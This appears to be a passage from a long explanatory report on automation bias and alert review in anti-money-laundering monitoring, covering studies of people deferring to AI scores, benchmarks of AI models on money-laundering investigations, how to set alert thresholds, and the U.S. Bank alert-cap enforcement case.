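The same reviewer can give a machine too little weight (the cry-wolf effect) and too much (automation bias), because the two can apply to different messages. An alert is a warning that something may be wrong, while a "low risk" label is a reassurance that probably nothing is. Someone who has closed false alerts for months has reason to doubt the warning and to welcome the reassurance, since it matches what they already expect.

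To illustrate the possible harm from this, suppose the invented bank from the earlier sections, with 400 true and 9,995 false alerts a month, buys a model that labels 90% of the false alerts and 20% of the true ones "low risk".

| Label | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 80 | 8,996 | 0.9% |
| High risk | 320 | 999 | 24% |

A reviewer who closes every low-risk alert unread will be right 99% of the time and will probably never learn about the 80 violations among them. Most high-risk alerts are still false, so the same reviewer may keep doubting those. If the team recognises 70% of the true alerts in the high-risk group, it catches 224 of the bank's 500 violations, or 45%. If it reviewed all alerts without risk labels and recognised the same share of true ones, it would catch 280, or 56%.

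Deferring to the label would also let the team skip the low-risk alerts and spend about 109 minutes on each remaining alert instead of 14. If the extra time raised the hit rate on high-risk alerts above 87.5%, the bank would catch more than 280 violations and be better off. So accepting the label could be a good policy for a bank that chooses it openly, measures the 20% and spends the saved time on the harder alerts. If reviewers adopt the policy without telling the bank, the bank still believes that a person has checked all 10,395 alerts, and reviewers may use the saved time only to clear the queue faster.

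Reviewers tired of false alerts may accept reassurance more readily. This prediction draws on two separate lines of research and is plausible, but the experiments below measure deference without first exposing people to months of false alarms.

### Pathologists and a fallible assistant

The cleanest measurement of this deference comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Participants first worked without AI, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

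The researchers used a real model instead of inventing its mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made large errors on many of the others, partly because they came from different datasets than its training images. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, since one kind of DNA test needs at least that share of tumour cells. They recorded automation bias when a participant answered correctly without the AI, then incorrectly after seeing its wrong estimate.

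Bad advice overturned a correct initial judgement in 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%. The share of initially correct judgements overturned must be higher, because the 560 include estimates that were wrong from the start, though people often describe the 7% as that share. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

In another 29 cases the AI's advice corrected a participant's mistake. At the 25% line, following the AI therefore introduced more mistakes than it corrected. Yet the AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results are possible because a small change in an estimate near the line can reverse the decision, while a large improvement far from the line leaves it unchanged. A bank is likely to face the same difficulty, since a model that improves reviewers' estimates of customer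 risk on average could still worsen their decisions about which alerts to escalate.

The 7% may overstate the bias. No group made its second estimates without AI, and people rarely give the same estimate twice, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency that happened to match the AI's mistake. Participants also rejected most advice that contradicted their first view, whether or not the advice was right.

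Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 cases in each condition, but it may have made them worse. The wrong answers missed the true figure by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, though the cases were too few and too widely scattered to rule out chance. There is firmer evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried, since their answers across all images moved significantly closer to its estimates under the countdown.

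*Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of the same data, found that the AI's figure influenced the final answer almost as much as the participant's own first estimate. Psychologists call this anchoring, giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. Participants who were more experienced, or more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less. This is a little worrying for banks, because the most experienced investigators usually work at level 3, while a newer reviewer at level 1 sees the software's verdict first.

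### A bank that showed investigators its scores

The closest evidence from a bank is an interview study, *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022). It draws on 23 interviews at a European bank between August 2020 and August 2021, with investigators, developers, model validators and the planners who distribute alerts.

The bank kept its 70 to 100 monitoring rules and added a model that scored alerts from the simpler rules from 1 to 100. It tested two ways of using the scores. In the first, the model closed the lowest-scoring alerts, which reduced investigators' workload by about 20%. A dedicated team checked the closed alerts, which investigators never saw. In the second, the model closed no alerts, but investigators could see whether it rated each one as low, medium or high risk.

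Some staff worried about the visible ratings. One investigator told the researchers that "knowing about this scale absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Another thought a low score might help some people decide but could also bias them. A planner did not know what a low score meant and could not recall any document that explained it.

Gerlings and Constantiou conclude that a higher risk score leads reviewers to put more effort into an alert. But they measured neither effort nor errors, so their conclusion rests on staff suspecting this bias in themselves. Some of the bias would be harmless, because risk scores are meant to direct more time to riskier alerts. It becomes harmful when a reviewer gives a low-scored alert so little attention that evidence in the file can't change the decision.

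The two versions also made different people answerable for mistakes. Developers had to justify the closures when the model closed alerts, but investigators were responsible again when it only displayed a score. They had to defend decisions the model had influenced, even though they couldn't explain how it had reached its score.

One remedy in the paper is to remove the score from the investigators' screen. Planners could still use it to send out the riskiest alerts first, a use they valued. Investigators might guess the score from the order in which alerts arrive, so a bank that hides it should mix some low-scored alerts into every batch. The bank could instead reveal the score only after the investigator has recorded a provisional decision. This would preserve an independent opinion and let the bank see how often investigators change their minds after seeing the score, but it would slow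 every review.

### Whether explanations help

Another remedy is to explain the score, on the theory that a reviewer who sees the model's reasons can notice when they are bad. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The analysts judged real past transactions, about 15% of them fraudulent, and could approve, decline or escalate each one.

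Analysts reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. They saw the transaction data alone, then the data with a fraud score, and then the data and score with an explanation. Three of the five explanation conditions used popular methods, which list the six features that moved the score most and colour them green or red. The other two were controls with fake explanations. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed features with no plausible bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address.

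| What analysts saw | Average time | Fraud recognised | Honest purchases judged fraudulent | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79 s | 49% | 19% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51 s | 49% | 12% | 2.2% |
| With a real explanation (three methods) | 58–67 s | 38–41% | 8–12% | 2.6–3.2% |
| With random features | 56 s | 39% | 10% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 62 s | 30% | 10% | 1.6% |

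With the score, analysts worked faster and made significantly more correct decisions, without recognising less fraud. The paper counts each escalation as ten minutes, so about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations and about six from quicker decisions. Money lost to wrong decisions, the measure closest to the retailer's interests, did not fall significantly.

The explanations slowed analysts down and brought no significant improvement on any measure, and real explanations did no better than fake ones. The lower share of fraud recognised could be due to chance, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a gap of ten percentage points is seven or eight cases.

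Confidence still rose. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with data alone, 24% with the score and 27% to 36% with real explanations. They recognised that the fake explanations were poor, but this didn't change their decisions much either. A bank therefore can't tell whether an explanation works by asking reviewers whether they like it.

The experiment has limits that matter for alert review. All three analysts went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may account for part of the gain in speed. The retailer also sent people only the transactions its model was unsure about, mostly with scores between 500 and 617 out of 1,000. Scores in that range are unlikely to reassure a reviewer, so the experiment did not test the "low risk" label that worries banks.

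Rajhans (2025) reached a more favourable result with security alerts in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students classified 16 alerts each, with four styles of explanation. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written reason, and 82% with confidence plus a reason they could open. They were right 78% of the time with a panel describing what would have changed the AI's recommendation, but took longest with it.

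People decided fastest with the written reasons, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Each person judged only four alerts per style, and nobody judged alerts without AI advice, so the results can't show whether people would have done better alone. Rajhans also works for a security vendor. Still, the difference between confidence alone and confidence with a reason conflicts with the retail experiment, perhaps because the two studies used different kinds of explanation. A list of six coloured features leaves the analyst to work out the argument, while two or three sentences can point directly to a fact the analyst can check.

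Written reasons generated by a language model are risky in compliance. A reviewer who closes an alert must usually record why, and a model can supply a fluent explanation. Pasting it in takes a few seconds, and the file then looks the same whether or not the reviewer opened the transactions.

### When the AI gives the first verdict

The harm from carelessly accepting a first verdict depends on how often that verdict is wrong. In December 2026, Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks, released L1 AML Bench, a benchmark for this kind of work. Bretton tested 14 leading models on the benchmark's 79 first-line money laundering investigations. According to Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, a model passed a case only if it made the correct decision about escalation and produced an accurate record that a bank could defend.

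The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of the cases. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 37%, GPT-6 Astra 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%. There were 24 cases that no model passed. In cases with ten or more counterparties (the people and firms on the other side of the customer's payments), the average pass rate was 13%.

The 43% is a pass rate for whole investigations, including the paperwork. It doesn't directly measure the share of launderers a model would catch, so Randall's summary that AI catches less than half misreads the result. Across all attempts, models matched the human analysts' decision 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts also produced a record that met the standard. More than half of the matching decisions therefore came with a record that fell short.

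The kind of error matters as much to a human reviewer as the number of errors. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of wrong decisions were errors of judgement, and the rest were errors about the data. A model could list the right warning signs and still recommend the wrong outcome, so a reviewer who checks only the facts would approve many of these recommendations. Eight of the models also missed necessary escalations more often than they escalated innocent activity, and a reviewer who already expects innocence is least likely to catch a missed escalation.

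The benchmark treats human analysts' decisions as the correct answers and has no independent truth to check them against, so some disagreements may be the analysts' mistakes. Randall reports no pass rate for people working under the same standard, so it is hard to say whether 43% is far below an ordinary level 1 team. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a similarly named benchmark built from 24 real cases, avoids this problem only by testing something narrower, the tracing of funds between accounts on the Ethereum blockchain.

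AI agents do better at collecting evidence. Taktile (2026), a software company, compared how well agents and human analysts searched for adverse news about 47 real businesses. The agents' evidence scored an average of 14.6 out of 20, and the analysts' scored 13.5. Repeated runs on the same business were 83% consistent, and Taktile says this variation is similar to the disagreement between senior analysts. This is a vendor's result on its own test, but together with Bretton's, it suggests having the agent gather the facts and a person decide what they mean before seeing any recommendation.

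Where AI does recommend closing alerts, the closures need more attention than the escalations. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026), whose author works for a bank, tested language models that banks can run on their own computers. The models sent far less work to level 2 than a fixed rule applying the same policy, and usually gave correct reasons. But they also cleared some people on sanctions lists whom the rule had escalated, and each model had its own pattern of mistakes. One safety test passed only because of a data error, which the author found by running the fixed rule on the same cases. The author concludes that people should review the alerts a model dismisses. A level 2 reviewer will see any alert that a model wrongly escalates, but nobody will see a wrong dismissal unless the bank checks for it.

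Letting software close alerts outright can go badly wrong. In May 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, issued an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York. The OCC found that flaws in the logic, data and method of the bank's automated triage had led the bank to close alerts that deserved further review, and that the bank had closed "a very high percentage" of all alerts. Willkie's *OCC orders NY-based bank to improve AML compliance controls* (2026) notes that the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

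Automatic closure avoids automation bias because no reviewer is involved, but all the protection then has to come from auditing the closures. One advantage over having a reviewer who approves every recommendation is that the bank knows which alerts nobody read and can estimate how many were closed wrongly by re-examining a sample.

### How careless closures become training labels

Many of these models learn from reviewers' earlier decisions. A developer takes a few years of closed alerts, labels those that led to a report as suspicious and the rest as innocent, and trains a model to predict the label. Banks have little else to use, since they rarely learn whether an alert was right. If a tired reviewer dismissed a true alert, the model will be trained on it as an example of innocent behaviour.

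The effect depends on where reviewers make their mistakes. Let *p* be the share of one kind of alert that is true and *h* the reviewer hit rate on that kind. Ignoring innocent customers whom reviewers reported by mistake, the training data will show a suspicious share of *p* × *h*. If the bank closes every kind of alert whose predicted share is below a limit *t*, the limit it is really applying is

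true share below which the model closes alerts = *t* ÷ *h*

With a limit of 2% and perfect reviewers, the model closes alerts that have less than a 2% chance of being true. If reviewers recognise only half of the true alerts, the model closes alerts that have less than a 4% chance of being true.

When reviewers miss the same proportion of every kind of alert, the model still ranks the kinds in the right order, and the bank can correct for the error by lowering its limit. But if they miss a larger proportion of one kind, the ranking is wrong, and changing the limit won't fix it. For example, if level 1 reviewers habitually close alerts on cafés because cafés take cash, the model learns that cash deposits at cafés are safe.

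Showing reviewers the model's score creates a feedback loop, because the next model is trained on their decisions. Suppose 5% of structuring alerts on cafés are true and reviewers recognise 70% of them. The first model then learns a rate of 3.5% and scores these alerts too low. Reviewers who see the low score look less carefully and recognise only 50%, so the next model learns 2.5%. If they then recognise only 35%, the third model learns 1.75%, although the true rate is still 5%. Because 1.75% is under the 2% limit, the bank starts closing these alerts automatically. Reviewers no longer see them and can't produce the labels that would correct the model.

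These figures are invented, and the published bank studies have not measured such a loop from start to finish. But each step could happen under ordinary conditions, and the problem would not show up in the bank's own statistics. Developers usually test a new model on past decisions, so a model that has learned the reviewers' mistakes will match the test data and appear more accurate as a result.

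Some specialists object that the law asks banks to report suspicion, so a model should learn what investigators find suspicious, whether or not a crime took place. This is a fair answer to the complaint that banks never learn which alerts involved real crimes. But it assumes that investigators looked properly, and an investigator who closes an alert by copying the machine's recommendation adds no new human judgement. A bank can weaken this feedback loop by training on alerts that people reviewed without seeing a score, and by sending reviewers a small random sample of the alerts it would normally close.

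### What the Swedish mammography trial did differently

Results can be better overall even when reviewers defer to a machine, and the strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual pair of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in image-reading work.

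The radiologists in the AI group could see the AI's risk scores, so they were exposed to the same influence as the investigators at the European bank. Some of them may well have overlooked cancers because the score was low. The trial did not separate out such cases, but the benefits of using the AI outweighed any harm they caused.

Part of the reason may be that the clinics used the score to decide how many people read each image. Most images went to one radiologist, and those with the highest score went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. No woman got a negative result from the software alone. A bank could copy this fairly easily by giving low-scored alerts one brief human review and sending the highest-scored ones to two investigators who decide separately. That would save less time than closing alerts automatically, but a person could still catch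 some of the model's misses, and the bank would keep collecting human labels on every kind of alert.

A bank could also run the same comparison by randomly assigning customers to review with or without AI. Determining which reviews were right would be harder. The researchers could count missed cancers in both groups because a biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a woman whose cancer the radiologists missed may return with symptoms within a couple of years. Launderers who escape detection don't later identify themselves, so a bank would have to measure misses by having experienced investigators re-examine closed alerts from both groups, without knowing which group each alert came from or what the AI recommended.

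Alerts also differ from mammograms in where the evidence is. A radiologist has the whole image on the screen and can read it quickly, while evidence about the café owner may be in several systems, and a reviewer can skip the one that matters. A brief human review may therefore protect a patient better than it protects a bank. If a bank adopts the Swedish arrangement, the single reviewer of a low-scored alert needs enough time and access to records to be able to disagree with the score.

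## Setting the alert threshold

The bank controls how many alerts await review by setting the threshold, and that number largely determines how long a reviewer can spend on each one. Lowering the threshold catches more violations, but it also flags more innocent customers and leaves reviewers less time per alert. The usual methods for choosing a threshold are based only on the monitor, and the best choice can change when the reviewer is also taken into account.

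### Choosing a point on the curve

A bank runs the monitor over past items that it has labelled as violations or innocent activity, and records the recall and precision at a range of thresholds. Plotting these pairs gives the precision-recall curve. At the lowest threshold, the monitor flags everything, so recall is 100% and precision equals the base rate. As the threshold rises, recall falls and precision usually improves.

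Suppose the hypothetical bank from the earlier sections, which checks a million items a month with 20 reviewers, is comparing its current alert threshold with a stricter one.

| | Looser (present) | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 70% |
| Share of innocent items flagged | 1% | 0.4% |
| True alerts | 400 | 350 |
| False alerts | 9,995 | 3,998 |
| All alerts | 10,395 | 4,348 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 8.0% |
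| Time per alert | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |

The looser setting adds 6,047 alerts, of which only 50 are true. Their precision is 0.8%, about a fifth of the looser setting's overall precision. A bank choosing a threshold should look at these extra alerts, since it will review the others either way.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which deals with alarms on AI agents, describes two ways to pick a point. One is to put a price on each outcome and choose the threshold with the highest net benefit:

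net benefit = (true alerts × benefit of each) − (false alerts × cost of each) − cost of running the monitor

The best threshold is the point below which the additional false alerts would do more harm than the additional true alerts would do good. This is the reviewer's escalation rule described earlier, applied one stage sooner and using the benefit of a true alert in place of the harm from a miss.

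*KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a design for checking payments in real time, prices an investigation at €35. At that price, the 6,047 extra alerts would cost about €212,000 a month, or €4,200 for each extra true alert. The looser setting is worthwhile only if flagging one more violation is worth more than €4,200. Banks can calculate the cost of review from their payroll, but they have no comparable figure for a missed launderer, whose harm falls mostly on other people, so the method depends on a guess.

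The other way is to fix an alert budget and find as many violations as possible within it. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, give the example of a 20-bed intensive care unit. A monitor that scores each patient six times a day can raise up to 120 alerts a day, so an alert rate of 5% means six alerts. If the staff will tolerate only two, the rate can't exceed 1.7%. They may also insist that at least one alert in three be useful. Martin-Loeches and Cai want the hospital to agree on these limits with the staff before anyone trains the model, and they stress that the figures are only an illustration. At the invented bank, if a careful review takes 30 minutes, 2,400 hours allow 4,800 alerts a month. The stricter setting fits within that budget and the looser one exceeds it twice over.

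A limit on how many alerts staff can review also changes how a bank should compare monitors. *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) recommends two measures for a team that can review only the *K* highest-scoring items. Precision-at-*K* is the share of those items that are true violations, and yield at budget is the share of all violations found among them. Measures that average over all thresholds, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, can rank monitors differently. In tests of *KONTOGRAPH* on 303,129 payments, 44 of them confirmed positives, the most elaborate model had 32 times the area of the simplest machine-learning model. With a limit of 200 alerts a day, however, both flagged 40 of the 44. Two intermediate models also had a larger area than the simplest one but flagged only 34 and 35, a gap small enough that it could be luck.

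A single false-alarm limit for the whole bank can hide differences between customer groups. If false alarms average 1% across all customers, the rate could still be 10% among cafés and other cash businesses. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that a bank could require every group to stay under the limit, but this needs enough known cases in each group to set and test a separate threshold, and small groups rarely have that many.

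### Adding the reviewer to the formula

The cost calculation assumes that the bank pays for the extra reviews. If it keeps the same 20 reviewers, they will have less time for each alert, and their hit rate may fall. In that case, the threshold should maximise end-to-end detection (recall × hit rate).

Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of true alerts at the stricter setting, where they have 33 minutes per alert, and 70% at the looser setting, where they have 14. They would catch 315 violations at the stricter setting (90% of 350) and 280 at the looser one (70% of 400). The stricter setting would therefore find the bank 35 more violations with 6,047 fewer alerts. But if reviewers recognise 90% at both settings, they would catch more violations at the looser one (360).

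The two settings tie when

hit rate at the looser setting = hit rate at the stricter setting × (stricter recall ÷ looser recall)

In the example, this is 90% × 70 ÷ 80, or about 79%. The bank should keep the looser setting if reviewers using it recognise more than 79% of true alerts. Only the ratio of the two recalls matters, so the looser setting remains better as long as the hit rate falls by less than one-eighth of its starting value, whatever that value is.

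The laboratory searches by Wolfe and colleagues, described earlier, allow a rough estimate of how much lower precision alone would reduce a real team's hit rate. Interpolating between their miss rates for targets in one image in ten and one in a hundred suggests that a drop in precision from 8.0% to 3.8% would lower the hit rate by four or five percentage points, less than half of the 11 needed to make the stricter setting better. The rest would have to come from having 14 minutes instead of 33, and that effect depends on how long it takes to open the records that matter. In a bank where ten minutes is enough, the looser setting is probably better.

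Few institutions measure their reviewers' hit rate at even one threshold, and none of the bank studies described so far reports it. A bank could compare two thresholds without this measurement by randomly assigning half its customers to each and giving both halves the same review hours. It would then count the violations in each half that reviewers found and senior investigators confirmed. With the figures above, the expected monthly counts would be about 158 and 140. Chance could produce a gap of that size in any one month, so the bank would need roughly four months of results to tell the thresholds apart.

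### Looking below the threshold

A precision-recall curve depends on its labels, and a bank labels only the items somebody reviews. Items that never raise an alert stay unlabelled, so the bank's records don't show what the monitor missed. Developers often treat these items as innocent, which makes the problem worse. *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, which presents the money-mule model described earlier, drew extra "innocent" examples from customers nobody had reviewed, and acknowledges that undetected mules bias that group.

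Past alerts show how many true and false alerts a higher threshold would have removed, but not what a lower one would have added. A team that relies on its own history will therefore easily find reasons to raise the threshold but seldom any to lower it.

The usual remedy is to test above and below the threshold, which compliance staff call "above the line" and "below the line" testing. Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA (2023), lists both tests as good practice for fine-tuning thresholds after banks have set initial values from statistics such as percentiles of past transactions. Suppose the café owner's bank raises an alert at the fifth cash deposit just under the reporting amount. In an above-threshold test, the bank examines customers with five or six such deposits. If hardly any of them are suspicious, the bank may be able to raise the threshold. In a below-threshold test, investigators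 review a sample of customers with three or four deposits as if they had raised alerts. If many are suspicious, the threshold is too high. The cost rule determines how many is too many, because the suspicious share of the sample is an estimate of the precision of the alerts that a lower threshold would add.

A small sample of items from below the threshold can miss every violation there. If the invented bank moved to the stricter setting, the 6,047 items just below the threshold would include 50 violations. A test of 100 of those items would find none of them 44% of the time, and a test of 300 would find none 8% of the time. Investigators also miss some violations in the items they test, which lowers the count further, and they may expect an item to be innocent if they know it comes from below the threshold. Mixing the test items unmarked into the ordinary queue avoids that expectation.

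Below-threshold tests also cover only items near the threshold. At the looser setting, the monitor misses 100 violations among about 990,000 items that raise no alert, or one in 9,900. Finding one by random review, at 14 minutes an item, would take the whole team nearly a month. Some of those violations may be far from any threshold because the rule measures the wrong thing. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the examination manual that US bank regulators share, gives the example of a structuring rule that flags only daily cash transactions above $10,000. That rule misses the customers it is meant to catch, and checking a few transactions at $9,900 would reveal the flaw only if the tester understood the scheme.

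For this reason, examiners following the FFIEC manual also start from customers instead of alerts. They choose accounts based on risk, read two or three months of statements, pick out anything unusual, and only then check whether the monitoring system flagged it. They are far more likely to find unusual activity this way than by reviewing random accounts, but because the sample is weighted toward risk, the results can't be used to measure the system's recall across all customers.

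### The alert caps at U.S. Bank

According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), U.S. Bank's own tests found serious misses, and the bank responded by ending the tests.

The bank, then the fifth largest in the United States, began using a commercial monitoring system in 2004. One part of the system scored how unusual each customer's activity was, and the other applied 22 rules. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the first part to produce a fixed number of alerts a month. It lowered that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped the six rules that produced the most alerts.

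A threshold raises an alert for every customer whose score is high enough, whereas a monthly cap limits alerts to the customers who score highest that month. When suspicious activity increases, a cap therefore lets a larger share of it through.

From 2007, U.S. Bank ran below-threshold tests on its rules. According to FinCEN, the bank's anti-money-laundering staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The U.S. Department of Justice describes the same finding as rates averaging between 30% and 80%. The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study filed about one SAR for every 25 alerts they reviewed, so the alerts U.S. Bank was discarding were perhaps ten times as likely to lead to a SAR as the alerts those banks reviewed.

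Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. That would have required more investigators, and the bank had only about 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee had already written that the number of rule alerts reviewed was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". In a December 2009 memo, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer called the staff "stretched dangerously thin" and warned that a regulator could argue the test results required more reviews. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests and kept the caps. FinCEN concluded that it did so because the tests showed the bank was failing to deal with a continuing problem.

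The OCC, the bank's regulator, had warned the bank several times against basing its monitoring on the size of its staff. According to FinCEN, the bank tried to hide the caps from the OCC. When employees mentioned the caps in a draft presentation for the chief executive in 2013, the chief compliance officer removed the references. The employee who managed the monitoring software also prepared its validation reports, and a colleague signed them after checking that they made sense. The bank began to correct the problem only in June 2014, after questions from the OCC led it to hire outside lawyers.

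A consultant then sampled 68 accounts that the rules had flagged in 2013 but the caps had suppressed. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them (38%), or in 21 (22%) of 97 suppressed accounts from the scoring part. The samples are small, and an unexplained account is weaker evidence than a filed SAR, but the findings support the bank's earlier tests.

The consultant also estimated that a monthly limit of 1,000 scoring alerts instead of 500, between April 2006 and December 2008, would have led to 561 more SARs. If the lower limit applied throughout those 33 months, that is one SAR for about every 29 extra alerts, close to the usual rate at other banks. Alerts just below the rules' limits were much more likely to warrant a SAR. The comparison is loose because the two estimates come from different years, but it suggests that the bank could have found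 more suspicious activity with the same staff by reviewing fewer scoring alerts and more rule alerts. Assuming violations are equally serious, a bank with several thresholds and a fixed number of reviewers does best when the next alert below each threshold is about equally likely to be worth reading. Below-threshold tests show how far the bank is from that point.

After a 2015 order from the OCC, the bank re-examined transactions from selected periods, mostly of six months. This generated 24,179 more alerts, and the bank filed 2,121 late SARs on transactions worth about $719 million. Not all of the late SARs resulted from the caps, since the review also covered high-risk customers and money transfers that the bank had not monitored. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of them to alert suppression, which included a rule against repeat alerts within 90 days, while the U.S. Department of Justice counts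 987 from lifting the caps and widening the rules.

In February 2018 FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty. Fines and forfeitures in the case totaled more than $613 million, according to Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*. Two years later FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000, saying that subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

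### Tuning to risk and tuning to headcount

The FFIEC manual states that the volume of alerts and investigations "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels." A bank is supposed to work out which activity is risky enough to examine, set its thresholds accordingly, and then hire enough people. U.S. Bank broke this rule by setting its thresholds to fit the staff it had.

Many practitioners would reply that everybody sets the threshold partly by how many alerts their staff can review. Nahimana and Gaba call capacity "the binding constraint" and argue that nobody can operate a monitor that raises more alerts than investigators can review, however well it detects violations. The money-mule team chose its threshold partly because analysts could handle only about 100 cases a week. The FFIEC itself concedes in its manual that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction.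 Once a bank accepts that some violations will go unexamined, the number must depend partly on the size of its staff.

Analyst capacity can change which policy is best. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in instant payments, compared a fixed rule that automatically blocks the highest-scoring payments with a policy that adapts to the number of analysts available. With plenty of analysts, losses were 12% under the fixed rule and 22% under the adaptive policy. With half as many analysts, there was no clear difference between the two. The simulated criminals were the same in both cases, so a threshold policy chosen from risk alone would have missed this effect. Money laundering monitors seldom block payments, and the simulation's exact figures do not apply to them.

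Review capacity is a legitimate factor in setting the threshold, and the manual's word "solely" allows for this. That does not excuse U.S. Bank, which had tested what its alert limits missed and found that about half of the extra reviews would lead to a report. If a bank sets a threshold to fit its capacity, tests below it, and finds one suspicious case in 500, it has a reasonable argument for stopping there. If it finds one in two, it has to hire, move reviewers from less productive rules, or improve the monitor. A bank is tuning to risk rather than headcount if the test result can change its threshold or its staffing.

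Some tension remains with the alert budgets that Martin-Loeches and Cai recommend for hospitals, since a fixed number of alerts a day is a cap. One difference is that nurses and doctors continue to see a patient whom the monitor has not flagged, while a bank customer below the threshold may get no human attention. The bank also has a legal duty to report activity it has reason to suspect, and a hospital's early-warning score carries no such duty. Finally, Martin-Loeches and Cai want the budget to reflect the consequences of missing a patient and to change with experience, whereas U.S. Bank kept its caps after experience had shown what they missed.

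Regulators have struggled to write this distinction into rules. New York's financial regulator proposed forbidding banks from changing a monitoring system in order to reduce the number of SARs. Banks objected that this would stop them from removing mistaken alerts. The final rule, issued in 2016, dropped the ban and required documentation instead, according to Greenberg Traurig's *NYS Department of Financial Services Adopts Final Rule*. Documentation lets an examiner question why a bank changed a threshold, but it doesn't ensure that the bank's reason was good.

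US policy is moving towards giving banks more discretion. A rule proposed in April 2026 would let them direct more resources to higher-risk areas and fewer to lower-risk ones, according to FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026). The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that the Fed's supervision would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. These changes would make a high threshold on a low-risk product easier to defend. Caps that stayed in place for five years and suppressed thousands of reports would presumably still count as a systemic failure.

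### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

Tightening the alert threshold removes some true alerts along with false ones, and loosening it adds some of both. If true alerts rise while false ones fall, something other than the threshold has changed, usually the detector.

The money-mule model that the Singaporean bank OCBC built seems to be such a case. Analysts received more alerts each month than under the old rules and confirmed a larger share of them (89%, up from 61%). These figures imply that confirmed mules rose from about 129 to 269 a month, while false alerts fell from about 82 to 33. Adjusting the old rules' thresholds could not have produced both changes, although an unusually busy first month for mules could explain part of the rise in confirmed mules. The model combines 280 features, whereas each old rule tested only one, such as the number of new payees.

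The new model's developers set its alert threshold at a score of 0.8 because that gave the best F1, a single measure that balances precision and recall, and because the resulting queue suited the analysts. On past cases this threshold gave a precision of 91% and a recall of 82%. However, *Detection, Attribution, Narration* calculates that recall only from reviewed cases, and analysts review only about 100 of the 20,000 to 30,000 cases the model scores each week. If 0.5% of 25,000 unreviewed cases were mules, a rate invented here for illustration, the bank would be missing 125 a week while confirming 89, and true recall would be about 42%. The bank could estimate the actual rate by reviewing a sample of cases below the threshold.

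In a hospital, most of an alert model's apparent improvement over an existing score can come from the choice of threshold. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (Joshi, Wood and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that warns staff at an English hospital when a patient may soon need intensive care or die. The paper compares the model, on 2,625 patients, with NEWS2, the standard score that British hospitals calculate from vital signs. Its headline result is a precision of 60% for the model's red alert, against 16% for NEWS2 at its usual emergency threshold of 7.

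| Alert | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| NEWS2 of 7 or more | 38% | 16% |
| NEWS2 of 9 or more | 18% | 23% |
| Model, amber | 20% | 45% |
| Model, red | 14% | 60% |

The red alert has nearly four times the precision of the usual NEWS2 alert but barely a third of its recall. A fairer comparison is between the amber alert and a NEWS2 score of 9 or more, which catch similar shares of deteriorating patients. The amber alert's precision is about twice as high. So the model is a better detector, but the rest of the red alert's gain, roughly another factor of two, comes from accepting more misses. Joshi and colleagues considered a lower threshold that would have matched NEWS2 at 7, but rejected it because it would have raised too many alerts. They suggest using the model alongside NEWS2, which would keep the higher recall but leave staff with all the old alerts as well as the new ones. They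 did not measure whether staff responded better to the more precise alerts, so the study can't show whether the added precision made up for the lost recall.

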